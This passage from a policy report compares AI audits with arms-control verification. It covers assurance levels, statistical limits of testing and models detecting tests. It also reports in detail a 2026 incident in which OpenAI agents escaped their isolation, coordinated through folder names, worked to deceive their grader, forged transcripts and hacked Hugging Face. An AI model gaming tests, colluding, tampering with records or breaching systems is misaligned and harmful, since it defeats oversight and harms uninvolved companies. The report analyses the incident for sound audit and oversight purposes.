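| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, some private documents | Standard tests found no sign of a given danger | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
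| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, test logs, safety documents, staff interviews | The company's own test results are reproducible, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, constant monitoring, any relevant employee | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware |
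| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware inspections, visits at short notice | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it is trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The largest step is from level 2 to level 3. At levels 1 and 2, the auditor assumes the company is not actively deceiving anyone, so the audit can catch carelessness but will probably miss fraud. A level 1 auditor takes most of what the company says at face value, and some professions would not call this an audit.

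Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2, as a near-term goal, for those closest to the state of the art. In January 2026 they judged that auditors could already work at level 1 and could reach level 2 by the middle of the year. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if companies and governments invested heavily and soon. They intend level 4 for cases where the stakes are very high and nobody trusts the company, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

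### Tests before release

Most outside work so far has been closer to level 1. In November 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, and its American counterpart published the results of joint tests they had run on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Both found that they could routinely get around the model's built-in safeguards. Anthropic had volunteered the model, and neither institute had the power to stop the release.

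In 2025, OpenAI was preparing to publish the weights of its model gpt-oss-120b. Nobody can recall published weights, so OpenAI tested whether a malicious user could retrain the model until it crossed the company's threshold for dangerous abilities. METR, a research organisation that studies what AI models can do without human help, reviewed the methods and results and made 17 recommendations to OpenAI's researchers and internal safety advisory group (METR, 2025).

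OpenAI set the scope of the review. Each recommendation had to concern catastrophic risk, improve or add to the tests, and be feasible for OpenAI within 14 business days using data it could obtain. These conditions are sensible for a company with a release date, but they exclude recommendations that would take longer to carry out, even when the problem is serious.

### What a clean result proves

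Even a test with full access can only sample a model's behaviour. Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 test runs without a failure, a model's failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 failures in a million uses, at 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. A failure rate of 3 in 1,000 may be acceptable for a model that sometimes gives a wrong recipe, but not for one that might sometimes help to make a weapon. To bring the bound down to one failure in a million, a tester would need about three million runs without a failure.

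The bound also holds only if the test runs resemble real use. A model that detects tests may behave better in them, just as Volkswagen's diesel cars emitted less when their software detected an emissions test. Suppose a model detects 90% of its tests and always behaves well in those, but never mistakes real use for a test. Only about 100 of the 1,000 clean runs are then evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the bound rises from 3 in 1,000 to 3 in 100. If the model detects every test, the clean runs give no bound.

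Testers can respond by making tests more realistic, mixing them with real traffic, or looking inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test. Looking inside the model requires more than black-box access. A company can also invalidate a test by seeing the questions in advance and training the model on them, so Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the company can neither observe nor influence.

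The formula also assumes that each run is independent of the others, but AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using tools) can affect one another. This happened on a large scale at OpenAI in July 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In its test, ExploitGym, each agent had to use a known flaw in a program to extract a secret code. This was unintentionally impossible for an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs, and agents given those programs began looking for ways to cheat.

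The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they all downloaded software through the same internal system. They found that they could create folders there whose names other agents could read. On 8 July one agent used a folder name to ask for help. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way.

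Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes without using the flaws. They could have submitted these codes and received full marks, because OpenAI was not checking how they had obtained their answers. But the agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and their recorded reasoning shows that they expected a grader to read their transcripts and reject the codes. Hundreds of them therefore worked on deceiving the grader they expected.

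Some of the agents inferred that Hugging Face, whose website is the leading store of AI models and datasets, might have information about how the grader worked. On 10 July an agent found working login credentials for the site. The next morning it uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server expose unrelated files, and by the afternoon another agent could run its own code on the company's machines. About 700 agents took part in the attack before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved company's systems from start to finish without human direction.

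The incident supports the case for auditing companies as well as their products. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes this model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that ran the other 5%. An audit limited to public products would not have covered the research model. Tests of one agent at a time would probably also have missed the worst behaviour, because it depended on the agents finding each other.

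### What the outside investigators saw

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July. Eight days later, OpenAI (2026) said it was working with METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to assess the models' behaviour, and with the security company CrowdStrike to assess what the models had done to the networks. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and published a joint report on 26 August. As Platformer points out, no law required OpenAI to publish this much detail.

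The three had unusually good access in some respects. They could read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, and they spoke at length with nine OpenAI researchers. At first OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. When they reported that the set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and eventually supplied about 1,300 transcripts, along with the contents of the message board.

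They also tested whether the larger set was complete by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the board. This kind of check is valuable because the company chose the data, and an auditor who only reads what the company provides can't tell whether it left out unfavorable material.

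The investigators also could not query the research model, because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident. They therefore could not find out whether it would attack again in similar circumstances or do something worse. OpenAI set the period the investigation covered, from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded earlier unauthorised message boards, which agents had used during training since May, and a later break-in at OpenAI itself that continued after the attack on Hugging Face.

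The agreed questions concerned what the agents did and why, so the investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its plans to fix them. This matters because OpenAI had been warned on 4 July, when the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, paused some tests and replaced the system the agents had been using to communicate. It approved a restart on 7 July, and the agents were communicating again the next day. An auditor of OpenAI's governance would want to know who approved the restart and on what evidence. The METR report gives the dates but does not judge the decision, which was outside its scope.

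According to The Decoder, METR thinks that in a full investigation, investigators should be able to run the models involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they would also retrain the model without parts of that data to see what caused the behaviour. The work at OpenAI included none of this, so it established what the models did in much more detail than why they were inclined to do it.

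### Reading evidence that the agents could alter

The agents had also tried to falsify the records. They found a way to run one command while the transcript showed another, and at least 7% of the transcripts contained such substitutions. METR found only small, obvious tests of the method but could not rule out subtler forgeries. A dishonest company might alter its own records, but here the system under investigation could do so without the company's knowledge.

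The investigators also had far too much to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so AI agents did most of the analysis. The agents produced well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model had lied to protect other agents, but wasn't confident it would have noticed.

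The analysis used free computing credits from OpenAI worth about $400,000. This is as much as Brundage and colleagues expect a whole level 1 audit to cost, so their estimates may be too low for incidents involving many agents.

METR took no fee but still faced some pressure. OpenAI could remove almost any non-public information from the report, although METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was removed without a note. METR also depends on companies inviting it in, and it writes that it knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from doing so. It says this affected some of its decisions in drafting and negotiating the text, but it stands by its findings. Gujarat's reform stopped factories from both paying and choosing their auditors. METR's experience suggests that removing the fee alone is not enough if the company still decides whether to allow an audit.

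### Who can demand an audit

The European Union has the strongest powers. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. If a company's documents don't show whether it is complying, or if a model may pose a serious risk across the Union, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can demand access to the model and its source code. If it finds a problem, it can order the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

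These powers allow the Commission to investigate models but do not require it to examine every one. Routine outside testing comes from a voluntary code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, but they choose the evaluators themselves. They can also skip independent testing if a model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they have tried and failed to find qualified evaluators.

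Illinois's Senate Bill 315 calls for annual audits of frontier developers. A yearly audit suits things that change slowly, such as who has authority to stop a release, but it suits models less well because a developer may release several in a year. Brundage and colleagues propose that each major release or serious incident trigger its own review.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state designate private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. This defence might attract companies that no regulator could compel to take part. But certifiers would compete for developers' business and could win it by being lenient, so the state would have to be ready to revoke the designation of lax certifiers.

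Another Californian bill, AB 1405, would in its 2025 text require people who audit AI systems to enrol with the state, and would let the public report misconduct by them. The bill would not require any developer to commission an audit, but it would give the state a list of auditors and a way to learn about misconduct, both of which New York lacks for its hiring law.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer, and OpenAI promised to do the same. A permanent evaluator could have asked about the restart on 7 July as it happened, instead of reading about it three weeks later. But evaluators who share an office with the staff for years may become reluctant to embarrass them, and a company that invited them can ask them to leave.

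### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. They agreed to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and have an independent board committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

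CNA (2026) reports that the companies met administration officials on 3 December and agreed on a timetable. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they "will aim" to have the board committees meet by then.

The order is odd because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has to set the standards for the controls the auditor will examine. The timetable also leaves little room for a thorough audit before the first board meeting, since one month is enough for a short level 1 assessment but a level 2 audit takes several.

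The accord lets companies choose their auditors, and the companies will presumably also pay them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm that helped design a company's safety controls could apparently then audit them. Even New York's hiring law disqualifies auditors who worked on the software they examine. The gap Desai describes is real, though her company sells AI audits and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms.

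If the auditor finds a serious problem, the accord expects the company's own team to fix it and the board committee to oversee the response. The accord doesn't require anyone to report the problem to a regulator. If the finding became public, people who had been harmed could still sue. OpenAI already faces a class action over the attack on Hugging Face, which alleges that it broke California's law against computer intrusion. But the threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to prefer audits that find little or stay private, as employers in New York apparently did.

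### Trade secrets

The most common objection to deep access is that auditors could leak valuable secrets or become targets for spies. Stolen weights could be worth far more than the audit, and an auditor who works for several developers might unintentionally carry ideas from one to another.

Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already let financial auditors see their accounts, security testers probe their networks and possible buyers review their plans. Auditors can work at the company's offices on monitored computers, and only a few of them need to see the most sensitive material. Technology may eventually help too. OpenMined, which builds privacy software, has tried a system with Anthropic and AISI that lets each side keep its secrets during a test, though so far only on small models not in commercial use.

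The work at OpenAI suggests that the confidentiality problem is manageable. The investigators read unredacted transcripts and quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in their private report. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. Readers lost some detail but still got a 91-page account of the incident. But a company that wants to refuse access can always cite confidentiality. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors count an unjustified refusal against the company, as financial auditors do when a client withholds records.

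### Too few auditors and no agreed standards

A good auditor of frontier AI needs to understand models, computer security and how large companies make decisions. Few people know all three, and the developers can usually pay them more than auditors can. One remedy is to combine specialists under a lead auditor. Desai describes a joint service from the American accountants' professional body and a company that certifies AI agents. The service combines a conventional examination of a company's controls with technical tests that the certifier repeats every quarter.

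Automation lets a small staff do more work, but the investigators at OpenAI had to trust AI agents they knew were unreliable. They still thought using the agents was worthwhile, because three people could not have read the transcripts in the time available. Software is probably good enough for routine checks, such as confirming that the public version of a model is the one the auditor tested.

There are also no agreed criteria for passing an audit. Two developers could both report favourable results even if one audit covered the public chatbot and took three weeks, while the other covered the whole company and took six months. Brundage and colleagues propose a body that would accredit auditors, inspect their work and revoke the accreditation of bad ones, under standards approved by the government. They base it on the American board that supervises financial auditors. This would make audits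 easier to compare, but it would not by itself remove the conflict of interest.

Fixed standards also make cheating easier. If developers know the 500 questions on a test, their models will soon do well on those questions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods within a common process, which makes cheating harder but also makes audits harder to compare. The best compromise may be to publish what a model must not do and keep the test questions secret.

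### False assurance

A weak audit could do harm by making people trust a system they would otherwise treat with caution. Customers may read a clean result as a general endorsement even if the auditor examined only one model for three weeks. The developer benefits from this misunderstanding, so it has little reason to correct it.

The assurance levels partly address this. Each report would state its level, its assumptions and what it left out, and its conclusions would lapse once the company changed something important. This should help regulators and insurers, who read the details. It will probably help ordinary users less, since they are likely to hear only that the model passed.

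The objection is strongest against audits that no company can fail. Better access alone would not fix them, since Gujarat's auditors could visit the factories and still had a reason to invent figures. Brundage and colleagues accept the point for assurance levels 3 and above, where they would require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor. They want work on alternative ways of paying auditors to start urgently. The White House Accord does not require auditors to be paid by a third party.

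## Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties

An audit can change what a company does because a regulator, a court or a customer may act on a bad result. States have no regulator above them, so a treaty that limits their weapons has to make compliance in their interest. The argument that treaties can do this assumes an arms race that neither side wants. If two rivals both build a new weapon, both pay for it and neither is safer. But the worst outcome for each is to go without the weapon while the other builds it in secret, so both build. Verification is meant to remove this reason to build by letting each side check whether the other is building the weapon.

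The checks don't have to be perfect. Suppose a state would gain G by building a banned weapon in secret, and would lose L if inspectors discovered the work in time. If the chance of discovery is p, cheating pays on average when

(1 − p) × G > p × L, which is the same as p < G ÷ (G + L)

If the loss is four times the gain, any chance of discovery above 20% should deter a state that calculates this way. If the loss is only a quarter of the gain, inspectors need a chance above 80%. If other states would do nothing about a violation, even a 99% chance isn't enough. The American strategist Fred Iklé put the problem in the title of a 1961 article, *After Detection—What?*

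Inspectors must be able to detect any violation large enough to change the military balance. When the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of nuclear warheads, ten hidden ones would hardly have changed it. A first bomb changes a great deal for a state that has none, so inspectors there have to detect a much smaller violation.

Inspection also creates a security risk for the state that accepts it. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns the base's layout, which would help anyone who wanted to bomb it. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is so rare because monitoring thorough enough to reassure one side often exposes too much of the other.

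Three treaties cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and they differ greatly in how anyone checks them.

| Treaty | In force since | Who inspects | What inspectors can look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970 | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Plutonium and enriched uranium, which are scarce and measurable |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Declared stockpiles and industrial plants |
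| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975 | Nobody | No routine inspections |

### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China, which had all tested a nuclear weapon before 1967, keep their nuclear weapons. The other members promise never to acquire any and to accept inspections. In return, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five weapon states promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

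Many members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons complain that the five recognised nuclear states have not kept their side of the bargain, and all five still have arsenals more than half a century after the treaty took effect. But a state without weapons also benefits from its neighbours' promises not to build them, whatever the five do. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine states have them today. Besides the five, these are India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined in 1991. The treaty isn't the only reason so few states have nuclear weapons, since American allies had less need for bombs of their own and many other states could not have afforded them.

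A member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. A country can therefore learn to enrich uranium as a member and build nuclear weapons after it leaves.

### How nuclear safeguards work

The NPT is easier to check than most arms treaties because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make. Only about 7 in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the type that sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant raises that share, usually with thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant has to extract it from the intensely radioactive spent fuel.

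Safeguards are the accounting, inspection and surveillance the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. A state tells the agency what nuclear material it has and how its plants are laid out, and the plant operators record all material that enters and leaves. Inspectors compare these records with the material itself by counting containers, weighing some of them and sending samples to a laboratory.

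The agency measures a possible theft in significant quantities, each roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb, allowing for waste during manufacture. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, or an amount of highly enriched uranium that contains 25 kg of uranium-235. The plutonium amount is a working figure and not a safe limit, because the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg and some physicists think a skilled designer could use much less.

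At the end of each accounting period, the operator calculates the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and ends with 580 kg. The material unaccounted for is 500 + 8,000 − 7,900 − 580, or 20 kg, which is two and a half significant quantities. The figure alone can't show whether the plutonium is stuck in the pipes, was mixed into the waste or was taken by someone, or whether the scales are slightly wrong.

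For a plant this large, 20 kg isn't even suspicious. A 1% error in measuring a yearly flow of 8,000 kg makes the result uncertain by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If the 80 kg is a standard deviation, a plant that has lost nothing will appear to have gained or lost more than 80 kg in about one year out of three. For the IAEA to have a 95% chance of noticing a theft, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the theft has to be about 3.3 times the uncertainty, which is 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

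More frequent stocktaking helps, but not enough. The plant handles about 667 kg of plutonium a month, so a 1% error in a monthly check is 6.7 kg, and the smallest theft that inspectors could reliably notice is 22 kg. That is still more than two bombs' worth, and a thief could take a little each month. The plant in this example is about the size of Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, which has a design capacity of about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. At Tokai, a much smaller Japanese plant, the gap between the plutonium expected and the plutonium measured reached 206 kg over 25 years. Japan reduced the figure to 59 kg in 2003 after a closer study of losses to waste and radioactive decay, and nobody found evidence of theft.

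Accounting alone therefore can't rule out a diversion, so the IAEA also watches the material. Inspectors put seals on containers and install cameras over storage pools and doors. If a seal is intact and the camera has run without a break, they don't have to measure the contents again. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge. Inspectors also have to return often, because a state with plutonium or highly enriched uranium on hand could make it into bomb parts within weeks. The agency aims to detect a diversion of such material within a month.

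### Iraq's undeclared programme

These checks apply only to material that a state has declared. Iraq was a member of the NPT, and in the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear site at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material in place. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to open the country to a search, and inspectors discovered a secret weapons programme that employed thousands of people. Iraq had been enriching uranium with giant electromagnets, a method most experts considered obsolete. Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors had not visited.

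The accounts of Iraq's nuclear material had been roughly correct, but its main weapons programme did not use the material the inspectors were counting. The inspectors found the programme because Iraq had lost a war and defectors told them where to look. Even then, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors caught up with a convoy of trucks carrying the programme's magnets away.

The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, an agreement that a state can add to its ordinary safeguards. A state that adopts it must report activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts, and inspectors can visit more places, often with only 24 hours' notice. They can also wipe surfaces for dust, which may reveal enrichment done there years earlier. The protocol makes a hidden programme harder to run because the state has to conceal the suppliers and workshops as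 well as the uranium.

More than 140 states have the IAEA's Additional Protocol in force, but it is optional, and the states most likely to cheat have the most reason to refuse it. Iran applied it from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021, and stopped both times during disputes with Western governments.

### North Korea: early detection, weak response

Inspectors caught North Korea much earlier. In 1992 it declared that it had extracted about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Plutonium slowly decays into americium, so a sample shows roughly when someone purified it. The IAEA's samples indicated several occasions, so North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it admitted. American satellite photographs also showed two sites that appeared to hold hidden waste. In February 1993 the agency demanded to inspect them. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the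 NPT.

The IAEA's board reported the case to the Security Council, which urged North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. China opposed them, and an attack on the reactor might have started a war in which North Korean artillery could shell Seoul. In June 1993, after talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal. The next year the United States offered fuel oil and two power reactors, and in return North Korea agreed to freeze plutonium production and stay in the treaty. Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. The deal collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in October 2006.

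In the formula's terms, p was high but L was small. More than thirteen years passed between the first evidence and the first test, far more warning than safeguards are meant to provide. Some of that time was useful, since the freeze kept about 8,000 used fuel rods, with enough plutonium for several bombs, under observation until 2002. But no government was willing to impose a penalty that outweighed what North Korea's leaders expected to gain from a bomb.

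### Iran after the strikes of 2025

The IAEA inspected Iranian sites almost daily until June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. The limit was 3.67% under a 2015 agreement that the United States left in 2018. A bomb normally uses uranium enriched to about 90%, but most of the enrichment work is done by 60%. A plant that loses no uranium-235 has to remove about 988 uranium-238 atoms from every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium to reach 60%, and only about four more to reach 90%. Iran's 440.9 kg contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

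On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The United States joined the attack, and within 12 days the two countries had destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed nuclear sites. A second war with the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, and the heavy fighting wound down in April without a settlement.

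In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, wrote that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's enriched uranium more than a year earlier. It can't locate the 440.9 kg, or another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. Reuters reports that the agency also doesn't know where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Inspectors visited the power station at Bushehr in September, but no other facility, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

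Grossi wrote that the agency can't rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that this is a failure of verification, not evidence that Iran is building a bomb. Iran denies that it is building one. In October Grossi said he had seen no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the damaged sites, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. But satellite images of the damaged buildings wouldn't reveal a few hundred kilograms of uranium stored in a tunnel.

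Iran objects to inspection for the reason Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict. It accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes, and The Business Times notes that attacks have followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months. In November the United States offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran replied that the offer might tempt inspectors to spy, and Grossi promised to try to protect confidential information. Iran now argues that it doesn't have to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, says the inspectors can't see the damaged sites until the war is permanently over and Iran's conditions are met.

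The fear is reasonable, but Iran could use the same argument to hide a bomb. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" in November. The strikes were a much harsher response than any North Korea faced, and they probably set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium by years. They also ended the checks that would show whether Iran is now trying to make a bomb from the material it already has.

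### Chemical weapons and the plants that could make them

Chemical weapons have no ingredient as scarce as plutonium. Thiodiglycol, which can be made into mustard gas, is also used in ink and dyes. Manufacturers use enormous quantities of phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War, to make plastics. Inspectors could never account for every kilogram. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose, and permits them for peaceful uses in suitable quantities. This wording also covers poisons invented after it was written.

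Each member of the Chemical Weapons Convention declares any chemical weapons it has and the plants that once made them, and destroys them while OPCW inspectors watch. It also declares civilian plants that handle certain chemicals or could easily do so. The treaty sorts the chemicals into three lists, or schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Nerve agents are on the strictest list, and a country may keep at most one tonne in total of the chemicals on it, for purposes such as research and testing protective equipment.

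In a normal year, the OPCW visits about 240 of the roughly 5,000 civilian plants open to inspection. That averages one visit per plant about every 20 years, although the OPCW visits the riskiest plants more often. Inspectors compare the equipment and records with the plant's declaration, and may take samples to check for undeclared chemicals from the strictest list. These visits are useful mainly because large-scale production of chemical weapons needs a sizeable plant, and a government that wanted to use a declared one would have to hide the work from staff as well as inspectors.

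The chemical industry helped negotiate these rules and mostly supported them. The treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it, so companies had a commercial reason to want their governments to join.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. Russia, which had the most, finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017. The United States destroyed its last munition, a rocket filled with sarin, in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, which eliminated the last declared stockpile in the world. The treaty's original deadline was 2007. The American delay was due more to cost, safety and local opposition to incinerators than to any wish to keep the weapons.

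No other treaty has eliminated so much of one type of weapon under international inspection. It helped that most armies had little use for chemical weapons. Troops can wear protective suits, the wind can blow the gas back, and a state with nuclear weapons does not need gas to deter an attack. The gain from cheating, G in the formula, was therefore small for most members.

### The inspection that nobody has requested

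Destroying declared stockpiles does nothing about undeclared ones. In March 2018, about six months after the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared weapons, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed which poison it was, but its inspectors did not look for where it was made.

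Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on challenge inspections, any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member's territory, including military bases, and the other member has no right to refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The inspected state may cover sensitive equipment and negotiate over which rooms the inspectors enter, but it must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern another way.

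No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997. A government that suspects a hidden laboratory may not know its address, and inspecting the wrong building would make the suspect look innocent. A request that names the right building might expose a spy, and the suspect can retaliate by requesting an inspection of its accuser. These reasons make sense, but after almost three decades without a request, few governments can fear one very much. The possibility of an inspection might still deter some cheating, although nobody can measure how much.

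### What Syria hid

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, a month after rockets filled with sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States was threatening airstrikes, and Russia and the United States pressed Syria to give up its stockpile to avoid the strikes, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*. Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The threat of force made it possible for other countries to help remove and destroy them during a civil war, which was a considerable achievement.

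Assad's government declared chemical weapons at 26 locations. The OPCW has since said it has reason to believe there were about 100 more, according to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). From 2014, its inspectors could not confirm that the declaration was complete. Abdulghany (2026) argues in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* that the inspectors had long suspected fraud but lacked physical proof.

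Victims of Syria's chemical attacks provided evidence that it still had chemical weapons. In April 2017 Syrian forces used sarin in Khan Shaykhun, and a year later someone used chlorine in Douma. The United States responded to both attacks with airstrikes (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). A joint UN and OPCW team blamed the Syrian government for Khan Shaykhun, and Russia then vetoed an extension of the team's mandate. In 2021 OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had punished a member this way, but the penalty was trivial for a government fighting for its survival.

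The inspectors found the weapons only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. In May 2026 the new government took an OPCW team to undeclared sites in the northern coastal and central regions. The team found 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Syria finds remnants of Assad’s chemical weapons*. The bombs matched types used in the 2017 attacks, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. Syria had therefore kept, or built after joining the treaty, the kind of weapon it had promised to destroy.

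According to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*, Syria's representative told the Security Council that the new government had arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents by June. Russia's delegate questioned the find and called for a depoliticised investigation. The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July, and in August its teams verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). In early November a team identified more equipment that was probably connected with making or using chemical weapons. But Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Flatoff's magazine that he did not expect ever to have a completely accurate declaration.

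The OPCW's methods changed little between 2014 and 2026, but by 2026 the Syrian government wanted the inspectors to succeed. While Assad was in power, inspectors could find gaps in his declaration but could not go to a suspected depot and look inside.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins for use as weapons, but it provides for no inspectors. The Soviet Union would not accept them in the early 1970s, and Western governments did not insist, partly because they doubted that biological weapons had much military use. The United States had already given up its own in 1969. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. In 2022 Russia complained about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. The Council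 rejected its proposal for an inquiry, with only Russia and China in favour.

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official custodians, but it broke the treaty from the start. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that hid much of the country's work on biological weapons. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Former participants have said that Soviet officials assumed the United States was cheating too. Without inspections, the United States had no good way to prove that it wasn't.

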